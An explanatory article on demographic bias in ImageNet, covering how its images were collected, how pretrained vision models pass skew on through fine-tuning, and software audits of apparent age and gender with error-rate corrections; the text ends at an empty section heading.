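# Demographic bias in ImageNet and how pretrained vision models inherit it

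## ImageNet, pretraining and two meanings of bias

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs from the web, which researchers first released in 2009. For more than a decade, developers have used it to train vision models (AI systems that work with pictures) before adapting them to other jobs. The collection contains many people, and it shows some groups far more often than others by apparent age, gender and skin colour. A model trained on ImageNet may therefore have already learned patterns tied to these traits before a developer adapts it. Whether the patterns remain in the finished product depends on how the developer adapts the model and which pictures they use.

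### The full collection and the 1,000-category subset

Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, count 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in the full ImageNet. The categories come from WordNet, a database of English that groups nouns with the same meaning into sets called *synsets*. Each ImageNet category is a synset with photographs attached. WordNet also links synsets by an "is a" relation (a coffee table is a table), which arranges the categories in a tree.

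Usually, though, "ImageNet" refers to ImageNet-1k, a subset a tenth of that size. The organisers of the yearly ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) chose its 1,000 synsets for contestants' programs to tell apart. It has about 1.43 million images, 1.28 million of them for training. The subset became famous in 2012, when a deep neural network won the contest by a wide margin, and most models that download sites describe as "ImageNet-pretrained" were trained on it.

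The full ImageNet had a branch of 2,832 synsets for kinds of people, called the *person subtree*. It held about 1.18 million images, or about 8.3% of the total. Its labels ranged from occupations to slurs. Yang and colleagues judged 1,593 of the synsets potentially offensive, and in 2021 the maintainers withdrew most of the subtree, leaving 130 synsets. ImageNet-1k has only three categories of people: bridegroom, ballplayer and scuba diver.

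Faces appear throughout the subset, even though only three of its categories are of people. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022) ran a commercial face detector on 1,431,093 of its images and had crowdworkers correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, 17% of the total. An average category has about 1,430 images, so the three categories of people can account for only around 4,300 of the images with faces. The other 98% or so show *incidental people*, who happen to be in a photograph of something else, such as an angler holding up a fish. Incidental people are more common in some categories than in others. Nearly 59% of clothing images and 48% of musical instrument images contain a face, compared with under 2% for birds and for insects. Counting faces also underestimates the number of people, since it leaves out anyone who has turned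 away from the camera.

The labels of ImageNet-1k almost never mention the people in the pictures. A network learns to answer "tench" or "sax", and anything it learns about anglers or saxophonists is a by-product. A count of people in ImageNet's person subtree cannot replace a count in ImageNet-1k, because a model trained on ImageNet-1k has never processed most of the subtree's photographs.

### Adapting a downloaded model

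Suppose an allergy clinic wants a model to help read patch tests, in which a doctor tapes small amounts of suspected allergens to a patient's back and checks the skin for a reaction days later. The clinic has 800 photographs, each of which the doctor has labeled "reaction" or "no reaction". That is too few to train a good image model from scratch, so the clinic downloads one already trained on ImageNet-1k. *Pretraining* means training a model on a large general dataset before training it for a specific task.

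An image model of this kind works in two stages. Many layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, the *features*, and a final layer turns the features into one score per category. In symbols, the score for category k is

s_k = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

where x is the image, φ(x) is the list of features, and w_k and b_k are the final layer's weights and offset for that category. During pretraining on ImageNet-1k there are 1,000 such scores, and training adjusts every weight in the network, inside φ as well as in the final layer, so that the right category scores highest. None of the 1,000 categories is a skin reaction. But a network that can separate a tench from a sturgeon needs features that respond to edges, textures and shades of colour, and these may be useful on skin too. The clinic therefore throws away the final layer and attaches a new one with two scores.

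The clinic can now train in either of two ways. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) defines *fixed-feature transfer* as training only the last layer while all other weights stay frozen. If φ(x) has 1,000 numbers, the clinic is fitting about 2,000 weights. The new layer can rely on any feature more or less heavily, but it can't change the features learned in pretraining. In *full fine-tuning*, every weight may change, starting from its pretrained value. The clinic's photographs can then change the features themselves, though 800 may be too few to change them much. It is also possible to retrain only some of the layers. For a tissue-analysis task, *A deep learning framework for histopathological analysis of pixel-level extracellular matrix variation* compared five models with progressively more layers open to retraining.

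The clinic's dataset is a realistic size. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) ran some of their tests with 128 or 1,024 of the roughly 130,000 images available for fine-tuning, because they considered small sets closer to many practical situations.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Dulhanty and Wong (2019), in *Auditing ImageNet*, described this routine as the standard process in computer vision: download weights from ImageNet-1k, adjust the network to the task, and continue training. Many newer vision models learn from far larger web collections instead, but the routine has persisted in medical imaging. In 2026, *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet* still described fine-tuning from ImageNet weights as the conventional approach for radiological tasks. The allergy clinic example is also partly based on real practice. *A Structured Review of Deep Learning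 Approaches and Image-Preprocessing Techniques*, a 2026 survey of software for reading patch tests, found that every reviewed study with an established convolutional network (the usual type for images) started from ImageNet weights. The review also questions whether these weights suit the task, since features that help with everyday objects may not separate a doubtful reaction from a weak positive one.

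Download counts give some sense of the scale outside medicine. In July 2026, the *Model card for mobilenetv3_small_100.lamb_in1k* on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, listed 22,936,709 downloads for the preceding month. The model is small, with 2.55 million weights, and was trained on ImageNet-1k. Its page includes code for running it without the final layer, as fixed-feature transfer requires. The median among the site's 3,000 most-downloaded models that July was about 197,500 downloads, according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*.

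The figure of 23 million counts downloads over thirty days, including automated retrievals by other software, so it is not a count of users, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning From the Best*. A single test server that downloads the model every hour would add 720 a month. It is also impossible to tell from a download whether anyone adapted the model or only used it to sort pictures into the original 1,000 categories. In an article on Hugging Face's site, Loïck Bourdois (2025) put image classification at 11.1% of downloads from the 50 most-downloaded publishers, but that broader category does not separate models by what they were trained on. ImageNet weights are clearly widely downloaded, but the counts do not measure how many working systems rely on them.

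### Underrepresentation and spurious correlation

"Bias" has several meanings in this field, and Wang and Russakovsky work with two. *Underrepresentation* means that a group has few examples in the data, so a model may work less well for that group. A *spurious correlation* is a link in the training data between a label and something irrelevant to it, such as gender, which a model can use as a shortcut. The clinic could have either problem without the other, as two imaginary versions of its 800 photographs show.

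| Version of the dataset | Group | Reaction | No reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few patients with dark skin | Light skin | 380 | 380 |
| | Dark skin | 20 | 20 |
| Reactions mostly in women | Women | 320 | 80 |
| | Men | 80 | 320 |

When few patients have dark skin, half of the photographs in each skin-colour group still show a reaction, so skin colour doesn't help the model predict one. The problem is that the model has only 20 examples of a reaction on dark skin, where redness can look different, compared with 380 on light skin.

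When most of the reactions are in women, neither gender is rare, since women and men supply 400 photographs each. But a model that ignored the skin and predicted "reaction" for every woman and "no reaction" for every man would be right 80% of the time. If half the women and half the men among next year's patients react, the model's accuracy will fall to 50%, and all its false positives will be women. Wang and Russakovsky measure this kind of harm by the *false positive rate difference*, which is the gap between the share of women and the share of men who are wrongly given a label, among people to whom it does not apply.

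Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put the distinction into mathematics. In a simplified form of their framework, the probability that a classifier gives to a label is the product of three factors: how well the relevant features of the image fit the label, how common the label is, and the ratio

P(a | y) / P(a)

where a is the group and y the label. Women make up 80% of the reactions in the gender-skewed photographs and 50% of the patients, so for them the ratio is 1.6. It lifts the probability of a reaction from 0.5 to 0.8 before the skin enters into it at all. Patients with dark skin, in the other version, make up 5% of the reactions and 5% of the patients. Their ratio is 1, and it shifts nothing. The remedies differ accordingly. Twice as many photographs in the same proportions would ease the scarcity of dark skin, but would leave the 1.6 exactly where it was.

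Real datasets can also have one problem without the other. Of the 12 that Yang and colleagues classified, MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures, had a spurious correlation but no imbalance between groups, while MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays, had an imbalance but no spurious correlation. Other X-ray collections do have spurious correlations. *Mind the GAP* (2024) cites research that found links between the labels and the patient's age, the scanning position and even the font of the text on the image.

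ImageNet-1k may well have both problems. Dulhanty and Wong estimate that only 1.71% of its faces appear to be over sixty, which is underrepresentation. They also estimate that the faces in several of its fish categories are overwhelmingly male. This could lead a model to learn a spurious correlation between men and fish, but a count of photographs cannot show whether any model uses it.

### Bias in data, in features and in decisions

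Training on an unbalanced set of photographs does not necessarily make a model's features encode gender, and a finished model whose features do encode gender does not necessarily make different errors for women and men. Researchers need to measure the features and the errors separately.

A model's outputs can reveal more about gender than the labels in its dataset do. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) took a network with ImageNet weights and fine-tuned it to recognise objects in COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes. They also trained a second program to guess from the correct object labels alone whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. It was right 67.7% of the time, against 50% by chance. The team then cut the data down to 3,078 photographs of men and 3,078 of women, with each object about equally common in both, and the program's accuracy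 fell to 53.2%. But guesses based on the fine-tuned model's output scores were still right 63.2% of the time, compared with 70.5% before the balancing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model picks up on things in the photographs that nobody had labelled. If children appear more often with women than with men, a model can learn to associate children with cooking, and so link cooking to women, even when the data show as many men cooking.

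The true gap is probably somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest, because the guesser had finely graded scores from the model but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset, and graded scores carry more information. The experiment also cannot show whether the leak came from ImageNet or from COCO, because the network started from ImageNet weights throughout.

It is just as uncertain whether bias in a model's features leads to bias in its decisions. Even if a patient's gender can be predicted from the features of the clinic's downloaded model, the new final layer could give those features almost no weight. Wang and Russakovsky raise this objection to earlier studies that measured bias only in image features. They cite language research in which bias in word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) had little correlation with bias in the task that used them. The clinic would have to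 measure the error rate for each group of patients on photographs not used in training. To attribute a gap between groups to ImageNet, it would also need a second model with a different starting point, adapted in the same way on the same 800 photographs.

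## How the collection of images produced the imbalance

The demographic proportions in ImageNet were a by-product of how its images were collected. Its creators set no targets for how many women, older people or people with dark skin to include. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team took category names from WordNet, gathered candidate photographs for each name from search engines, and paid workers to pick out the ones that matched. Each of these three steps made some kinds of photograph more likely to be included than others.

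### Category names

WordNet had around 80,000 noun synsets, and the ImageNet team aimed to collect 500 to 1,000 photographs for most of them. WordNet's compilers had no reason to consider whether a photograph could show a word's meaning. "Philanthropist" and "Bahamian" became categories, though nobody can reliably identify a stranger as either one from a photograph.

WordNet is also an English dictionary. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) point out in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* that some clothing styles, cultural events and household items have no English name. These could not become categories, which removed one way for photographs of the people who wear or use them to enter the collection.

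Even a category with an ordinary English name can favour some countries. "Ballplayer" in ImageNet-1k, for example, means a baseball player. For *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) gave people in Hyderabad, India, a list of labels and asked them to find web pictures representing each one in a community they identified with. The participants had trouble finding any pictures for some American labels, such as a baseball infielder.

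### Candidate photographs

For each synset, the team sent its synonyms to several search engines. Dulhanty and Wong list Google, Yahoo!, Microsoft's Live Search, Picsearch and the photo-sharing site Flickr. Search engines usually returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team added longer queries. For "whippet", which WordNet defines as a small slender dog of greyhound type, it added "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". The team also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, it had more than 10,000 candidates for an average synset. Only about 10% of web image results were accurate, so an average synset would have around 1,000 usable photographs.

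The top search results for a word are not a random sample of the things it describes, because search engines, Yang and colleagues argue, favor the most distinctive pictures of a concept. A search for "Bahamian" finds people in traditional costume. It may miss a Bahamian accountant at her desk if neither the photograph nor its caption connects her with the word. More visible categories are also affected. ImageNet's "mother" images mainly show women holding children, and its "beekeeper" images mainly show people with bees, though people in both categories spend much of their time doing other things. Yang and colleagues say stock photography makes the problem worse by adding many stereotyped pictures to the web.

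### Gender and age in search results

No study has measured the gender balance of the search results that ImageNet's team downloaded. The nearest evidence comes from later searches. For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of a set of occupations in July 2013. Three workers labelled the gender of the people in each picture. The researchers then compared the results for 45 occupations with US labour statistics. For an occupation in which half the workers were women, their model predicted that about 45% of the pictures would show women (95% confidence interval 38.9% to 48.2%).

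They also found weaker evidence (p = 0.06) that the results exaggerated stereotypes, making male-dominated occupations look even more male. In male-dominated occupations the two effects added up, while in female-dominated ones they roughly cancelled, leaving about the right share of women.

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study, taking their search terms from WordNet as ImageNet's team had. In August 2020 they collected the top 100 Google images for each of WordNet's 3,495 social categories, such as "physicist" and "neighbour". They had 6,392 workers classify the faces by gender, with three workers judging each face. The researchers then placed each category on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), and used patterns of words in Google News to place it on a similar scale for text. Of the 2,986 categories they could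 compare, 62% leaned male in images and 56% in text.

US census figures were also available for 685 occupations. The average score was 0.08 in the census, equivalent to 54% men, and 0.15 in Google Images, equivalent to 57.5% men. This gap of 3.5 percentage points is close to the five-point gap that Kay and colleagues found seven years earlier for an evenly split occupation.

Women in online pictures also tend to look younger than men. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos. The gap appeared in each of their sources, though its size varied:

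| Source | How the researchers knew ages | Women younger by |
|---|---|---|
| Google Images, social categories | Workers' judgement | 0.37 of an age band |
| Google Images, celebrities | Public records | 5.35 years |
| IMDb, celebrities | Public records | 6.5 years |
| Wikipedia, celebrities | Public records | 3.27 years |
| Flickr | Software's estimate | 0.18 of an age band |

Age bands are ranges such as 25–34, and they differ between sources. The Flickr result is especially relevant because Flickr supplied many of ImageNet's photographs. It is also one of the less certain results, because software that misjudges women's ages could create or hide a gap.

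These studies are only indirect evidence about ImageNet. Its workers sorted candidate images between July 2008 and April 2010, three to twelve years before the studies' Google searches. Both research teams that counted men and women looked at the top 100 results, whereas ImageNet's team went much deeper and used several search engines. The difference in depth is less of a concern because Guilbeault and colleagues report that their 2024 findings held when they collected more images per category and when they accounted for search rank. But most people in ImageNet-1k appear in pictures of objects and animals, and the results of a search for "banker" are little evidence of who appears in the results for "tench", a fish.

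### Where the photographs come from

Shankar and colleagues used web addresses and other clues to try to find the country of origin of the 14 million images in ImageNet's 2011 release. Around 45% of the images they could place came from the United States. Only 1% came from China and 2.1% from India, although the two countries together had more than a third of the world's population. DeVries and colleagues used location data from Flickr and also found far too few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia for their populations.

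The exact percentages may be off. Shankar and colleagues could identify the country of about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images, another large collection, and of a smaller share of the images in ImageNet. Photographs from Chinese websites may also have been harder to locate than those from American ones, in which case the true Chinese share would be higher than 1%. But only a very large error would bring China or India near its share of the world's population.

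The languages used to search for images explain part of the imbalance. DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for English nouns and for their Hindi translations, and the two sets of results looked clearly different. They describe most image datasets as starting from English words alone. ImageNet's team also searched in four other languages, but not in Hindi, Arabic or Swahili. Dulhanty and Wong note that Chinese was the only one of the four from outside Western Europe.

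The country where a photograph was taken affects which people, clothes and ceremonies a category contains, though it does not determine the skin colour of the people shown. When Shankar and colleagues showed an ImageNet-trained model bridegroom pictures from Hyderabad, it was likely to label them "chain mail". *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that the wildlife photographs in ImageNet-1k also come disproportionately from the United States and Europe. This affects which people appear incidentally in those photographs, since an angler pictured with a fish usually comes from the place where it was caught.

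### Checking by paid workers

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then checked the candidates. Each worker saw a set of candidates, the definition of the synset and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the photographs that contained the thing described. For every synset, at least ten workers first voted on a random sample of photographs. The team used these votes to calculate how much agreement the synset needed. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that a photograph showed a cat, but 83% that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining candidate until the confidence passed a set threshold.

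When Deng and colleagues had other people check 80 synsets, an average of 99.7% of the photographs were correct. Correct here means only that a photograph shows what its category names, so a category can be 100% correct even if all the people in it are men.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons why workers might add to the skew. People tend to answer "yes" when asked whether something is in a picture, and they do so more readily when the picture fits a stereotype. For the second reason, they cite an experiment by Kay and colleagues that tested a slightly different task. Participants saw eight pictures for an occupation, with a mix of men and women that the researchers varied, and chose one for an imaginary business presentation. They were more likely to choose a picture of the gender that dominates the occupation, even after the researchers allowed for how professional or attractive the people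 looked. By the main coefficient in their model, the odds of a picture being chosen are roughly twice as high if the gender it shows makes up 90% of the occupation rather than 10%.

However, participants in the experiment chose the best picture of a nurse, while ImageNet's workers decided whether each picture showed a nurse. Someone who would choose the woman as the best example could still accept pictures of both the woman and the man. The experiment makes it plausible that ImageNet's workers favoured stereotypes, but it doesn't show how often they did.

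There is better evidence that checking made the photographs within a category more alike. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt ImageNet-1k from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. They selected images by caption, without anyone looking at the pictures, and obtained 822,000 images in 915 of the categories. In almost two-thirds of the categories, the LAION images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's. They attribute this to ImageNet's workers seeing the pictures. A worker could reject a photograph of a tench because it looked odd, but a caption that mentions a tench does little to restrict what else is in the photograph.

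LAION and ImageNet draw on different websites from different years, which could also explain the gap, so Shirali and Hardt ran another test. They used photographs from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had repeated the original process with Flickr photographs from the same period and new Mechanical Turk workers. The photographs that fewer workers had selected were closer to the varied images from LAION. Because these photographs all came from the same source, the workers' choices are a much more likely cause. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) reports that, by contrast, photographs that all 36 workers selected are plain, obvious examples of their category.

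These tests compared whole pictures. A category with little variety in pose and background may also have little variety in the people shown, but neither test measured that.

Searching and checking both work worst for categories that are not visible in a photograph. No photograph proves that someone is a philanthropist, so workers have no basis for agreeing on an ordinary picture of one, but a picture of a man in a suit handing over a giant cheque might convince enough of them. The team required more agreement for difficult categories, which reduced the number of photographs that passed. With 10,000 candidates, however, a few could still pass, and they would tend to be the most stereotyped. For "ancient", which WordNet defines as a person who lived in ancient times, workers even approved pictures of artefacts with no person in them.

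This problem mainly affects the person subtree. The three categories of people in ImageNet-1k are easy to recognize by sight, and for the other categories workers were looking for an object or animal. A worker checking for a tench didn't have to consider whether the man holding the fish looked like an angler. The man is in the dataset because the instructions told workers to accept photographs regardless of clutter, a rule the team had introduced to make the collection more diverse.

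### Why the diversity measure missed the skew

Deng and colleagues measured the diversity of each category by averaging all its photographs pixel by pixel, shrinking the result to 32 by 32 pixels, and saving it as a losslessly compressed JPG file. They took a smaller file to mean a more diverse category, because photographs with different layouts average to something close to a grey blur, which compresses to a smaller file than the recognisable shape left by similar photographs.

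The method's result depends on where things are in the frame. If 1,000 photographs show white men in their twenties at different positions and distances from the camera, their average is a blur and the method rates the category as diverse. The average of 1,000 passport photographs has a clear head and shoulders, so its file is larger and the method rates the category as uniform, even if the photographs show equal numbers of women and men, of every age and skin colour. Even if every face were in the same place, a face a tenth as wide as the picture would be only about three pixels across.

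Dulhanty and Wong observe that the measure cannot capture age, gender or skin type. Its designers meant it to capture variation in appearance, position, viewpoint and background. Their published comparison covered elephants, okapis, pandas and platypuses, and the 2009 version of ImageNet did not yet include the person subtree.

### Skew from the world and skew from the pipeline

Some of the imbalance would exist in a perfectly fair sample of photographs, because some occupations and hobbies really do attract more men than women. If M stands for the percentage of men, the distance from an even split has three parts:

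M_dataset − 50 = (M_world − 50) + (M_search − M_world) + (M_dataset − M_search)

Part of the imbalance reflects the world, part comes from the web and its search engines, and part comes from the workers' checking of the images. For the 685 occupations that Guilbeault and colleagues compared with the census, roughly half of the male lean in search results (4 percentage points) reflects the US workforce, and the web and its search engines add the other 3.5 points.

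The workforce cannot explain why women look younger than men in pictures of occupations, because Guilbeault and colleagues found no clear difference between the ages of working women and men in the US census. In sales, women were older than men in every census year they examined, yet looked younger in Google Images. The gap among celebrities is harder to interpret, since the entertainment business may actually employ younger women.

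Bias in image search results comes from both the search engine's selection and the material websites publish. Most of the Google images in the 2024 study came from personal blogs, businesses, news sites and stock-photo sites, and the people who run them choose what to show. As Kay and colleagues point out, a search engine that represented such material faithfully would still return biased results.

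Some people appear in ImageNet only incidentally, such as anglers holding up a tench for the camera. There is no census of these anglers, but perhaps nine in ten are men. If so, ImageNet's fish photographs could accurately reflect fishing and still teach a model to associate men with fish.

The third part is unknown for every category. Researchers could measure it by repeating the process, as Recht and colleagues did, and counting the women and men in the candidate photographs before and after the workers vote.

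## Apparent age, gender and skin colour of the people in ImageNet

Nobody published a count of the people in ImageNet by age or gender until 2019, ten years after its release. That year, Dulhanty and Wong ran three models over the training images of ImageNet-1k and the whole person subtree, nearly 2.5 million photographs. They did all the labelling with software because hiring people would have cost too much. The audit's figures therefore depend on how often the models were wrong, and for which groups of people.

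### The 2019 audit

The first model, a small network called FaceBoxes, located faces and gave each one a confidence score. For each face that scored at least 0.9 out of 1, a second model estimated the person's apparent age in years, and a third gave a gender score from 0 to 1. Dulhanty and Wong split the gender scores at 0.5 into "male" and "female", because the datasets for training and testing such models use those two labels.

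The age and gender models were both versions of a network called Deep EXpectation (DEX). The age model was trained first on about 500,000 faces of known age, and then on 3,600 faces from the APPA-REAL collection, each with its age guessed by an average of 38 people. It therefore predicts how old a person looks.

The table gives the results as percentages of all the faces in each dataset. The female share is the percentage of faces within an age band that the model labelled female.

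| Apparent age | ImageNet-1k, male | ImageNet-1k, female | Female share | Person subtree, male | Person subtree, female | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 4.06 | 3.01 | 43% | 3.35 | 1.66 | 33% |
| 15–29 | 27.11 | 23.72 | 47% | 24.63 | 16.95 | 41% |
| 30–44 | 17.81 | 9.02 | 34% | 21.02 | 7.36 | 26% |
| 45–59 | 8.48 | 5.08 | 37% | 16.87 | 3.70 | 18% |
| 60 and over | 0.91 | 0.80 | 47% | 3.02 | 1.44 | 32% |
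| All | 58.38 | 41.62 | 42% | 68.89 | 31.11 | 31% |

The model labelled 41.62% of the faces in ImageNet-1k as female, and males aged 15 to 29 were the largest group, at 27.11%. The gender imbalance is greater in the person subtree, where females make up 31.11% of all faces and 18% of those that look 45 to 59.

Females also tend to look younger than males. In ImageNet-1k, 64% of females appear to be under 30, compared with 53% of males. In the person subtree, the figures are 60% and 41%. This fits the age gap that Guilbeault and colleagues later found in online pictures.

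ImageNet contains few older people. *Issues in Computer Vision Data Collection* (Dulhanty, 2020), a master's thesis that extends the audit, compared ImageNet with the 2009 US population because more of the dataset's photographs came from the United States than from any other country. People aged 60 and over made up 17.7% of Americans but only 1.7% of the faces in ImageNet-1k. Children under 15 made up 20.4% of Americans and 7.1% of the faces. People aged 15 to 29 made up a fifth of Americans and half of the faces.

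### The most skewed categories

Dulhanty and Wong also ranked categories by gender. They left out any category with fewer than 20 images, or with a detected face in less than 15% of its images. These eight categories came top of each list for ImageNet-1k:

| Most male | Male share | Most female | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracouta (a fish) | 94% | Brassiere | 89% |
| Ballplayer | 93% | Golden retriever | 88% |
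| Windsor tie | 93% | Bikini | 86% |
| Gar (a fish) | 93% | Maillot (a swimsuit) | 86% |
| Tench (a fish) | 92% | Tank suit (a swimsuit) | 85% |
| Rugby ball | 92% | Miniskirt | 85% |
| Barbershop | 90% | Cocker spaniel | 84% |
| Bulletproof vest | 89% | Gown | 84% |

Saxophones (89% male) and assault rifles (88%) come a little further down the male list. Fish, sport and firearms dominate that list, while clothing and dogs dominate the female one. Some of the clothing results are unsurprising, since brassieres are made for women. Anyone can wear a lab coat, but by Dulhanty's count only 38.46% of the faces in that category were female, compared with 14.79% for suits and 40.82% for academic gowns. Seat belts (51.82%) and neck braces (53.96%) were close to even.

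*Large Datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) used the same gender scores to compare 17 kinds of musical instrument. The scores skewed most towards women for harps, cellos, oboes, flutes and violins, and most towards men for drums, banjos, trombones, trumpets and saxophones. This pattern matches Western stereotypes about who plays these instruments.

The results for dogs are less trustworthy, because face detectors sometimes mistake dogs for people. Yang and colleagues checked Amazon's face detector by hand for their study of face obfuscation. It marked 12 nonexistent human faces in 50 pictures of Irish setters and 20 in 50 pictures of Bernese mountain dogs. Crowdworkers then removed most of these errors. Dulhanty and Wong used a different detector and had nobody correct its output. If it made this mistake about as often, a breed could pass the 15% threshold with no people in its photographs,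 and the gender model would have been assigning genders to dogs. The audit is therefore poor evidence that women appear with golden retrievers more often than men do, although they may.

Small samples are a problem in the person subtree. Several categories came out as 100% male, including "helmsman", "oilman" and "hacker", and "bombshell" came out as 100% female. One of the all-male categories is named after a single man, the American diplomat George F. Kennan. Some categories are tiny, and one with 20 images could qualify for the ranking with faces in only three of them. If men and women were equally common, three faces would all be the same gender a quarter of the time.

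The ImageNet-1k rankings use larger samples. The smallest category in ImageNet-1k has 732 training images, so every ranked category had at least 110 images with a detected face.

### Correcting the gender figures

The gender model made more mistakes with women than with men, which could create an apparent gap where none exists. On APPA-REAL's test pictures, it was right for 94.15% of males and 88.04% of females. Dulhanty and Wong also tested it on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), a set of photographs of parliamentarians that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru balanced by gender and skin colour. It classified every man in that set correctly, but only 83.57% of the women.

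Suppose a dataset has 500 women and 500 men, and the model makes mistakes at the PPB rates. It labels all the men correctly but labels 82 of the women male. The audit would report 418 women out of 1,000 people, or 41.8%. That is almost exactly the figure for ImageNet-1k, so a balanced dataset could have produced the same result.

The same reasoning gives a correction for any observed share. Let p be the true share of women, f the model's accuracy for women, and m its error rate for men. The faces that the model labels female are the women it gets right plus the men it gets wrong, so the observed share q is

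q = p·f + (1 − p)·m

Solving for the true share gives

p = (q − m) / (f − m)

For ImageNet-1k and the APPA-REAL rates, this is (0.4162 − 0.0585) / (0.8804 − 0.0585), or 43.5%.

| Dataset | Observed female share | Corrected with APPA-REAL rates | Corrected with PPB rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 41.6% | 43.5% | 49.8% |
| Person subtree | 31.1% | 30.7% | 37.2% |

The model's errors may therefore account for most of the overall gender gap in ImageNet-1k, but the gap in the person subtree is too large for either set of error rates to explain.

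The correction assumes that the model has the same error rates on ImageNet as on a benchmark, but there are reasons to doubt this. Women with dark skin account for most of the model's mistakes on PPB, and they probably make up a far larger share of the women there than in ImageNet. PPB uses the Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). The model was right for 95% to 98% of women with types I to III, but for an average of only 69% of those with types IV to VI. If nine in ten of the women in ImageNet-1k had types I to III, the model's accuracy for women would be about 94%, and the corrected share would be 44%, close to the APPA-REAL result.

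The model may also make more errors on ImageNet's pictures than on official portraits, for both genders. If it misclassified 15% of women and 15% of men, the corrected share of women in ImageNet-1k would be 38%, lower than the audit reported. Equal error rates move the observed share towards 50%, so correcting for them widens the gap between women and men.

The assumption fails for some categories. The corrected female share for brassieres is 100.7% with the APPA-REAL rates and 106% with the PPB rates. Because a true share cannot exceed 100%, the model must have made fewer mistakes with the women in those pictures than with the women in either benchmark, or more mistakes with the men.

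The correction matters less for the most skewed categories. It changes the female share of tench photographs from 7.6% to a range of 2% to 9%, so the faces remain overwhelmingly male whichever benchmark is more accurate. For lab coats the range is 40% to 46%, so women are still in the minority, but their share could be 4 to 10 percentage points below half.

APPA-REAL's results by age also make it possible to correct each age band separately. The model was much less accurate for children (79.19% of boys and 75.78% of girls) than for people aged 30 to 44 (100% of males and 91.72% of females).

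| Apparent age | ImageNet-1k, corrected female share | Person subtree, corrected female share |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 39% | 22% |
| 15–29 | 50% | 43% |
| 30–44 | 37% | 28% |
| 45–59 | 41% | 20% |
| 60 and over | 49% | 27% |

By this estimate, half of the faces in ImageNet-1k look 15 to 29 years old, and about as many of these are women as men. Most of the gap between the numbers of men and women at other ages is among people who look 30 to 59. In the person subtree, men outnumber women in every age band, and by about four to one among people who look 45 to 59.

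### Errors in apparent age

The age model's estimates for APPA-REAL's test pictures differed from people's guesses by an average of 5.22 years. The average error was 8.77 years for children under 15 and 8.40 years for people aged 60 and over, so the results for the youngest and oldest age groups in the audit's table are the least reliable.

When a model makes a large error on a young child's age, it must be an overestimate, because age cannot be negative. A nine-year error on a five-year-old gives an estimate of 14, and the same error can move a ten-year-old into the band for adults under 30. The audit therefore probably undercounted children, which may account for part of the gap between their share of faces (7.1%) and their share of the US population (20.4%).

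The shortage of older people is harder to attribute to the model's errors. If the model had misclassified many people in their sixties as being in their fifties, they would still be counted in the 45–59 band. But the two oldest age bands together make up only 15.3% of the faces in ImageNet-1k, compared with 38.6% of Americans in 2009. Even if everyone in the 45–59 band were really over 60, people over 60 would still be slightly less common than in the population.

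### A second count with different software

In 2020, Prabhu and Birhane ran a second set of models over ImageNet-1k, from the face-analysis toolkit InsightFace. They counted 73,746 men, with an average age of 33.24, and 26,840 women, with an average age of 25.58. Women looked younger than men in both audits, but they made up only 27% of the people counted in the second, compared with 42% in the first.

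The disagreement seems to be mainly over how many faces are female. Prabhu and Birhane report that the first audit's software detected 132,201 faces in the training images. If the published percentages apply to all of these, it labelled about 77,200 faces male and 55,000 female. For the same images, InsightFace labelled 71,439 male and 26,195 female. The two male counts differ by less than 10%, while the first female count is more than twice the second.

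The counts may differ because many of the extra "women" were not people. Prabhu and Birhane say that the first audit's pipeline produced more false detections, and the first audit's most female categories include several dog breeds. If most of the 29,000 extra female faces were false detections, the true share of women would be much closer to 27% than to 42%. InsightFace may also have missed real women's faces or labelled some of them male. Prabhu and Birhane did not publish its error rates by gender, so its figure can't be corrected as the first audit's can. Given the two counts and the corrections, the female share of the faces in ImageNet-1k could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

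The two sets of models also gave different estimates of gender skew and average age for individual categories, with correlations of 0.723 and 0.567 (1 would be perfect agreement). They largely agreed on which categories contain the most people, with a correlation of 0.973. Both sets had done well on the datasets their developers used, so Prabhu and Birhane take the differences on gender and age as evidence that such models become unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of photograph. The fish categories are so skewed by gender that moderate errors would still leave them lopsided, but a category that one model estimates to be 60% male could easily be balanced.

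### People the audits missed

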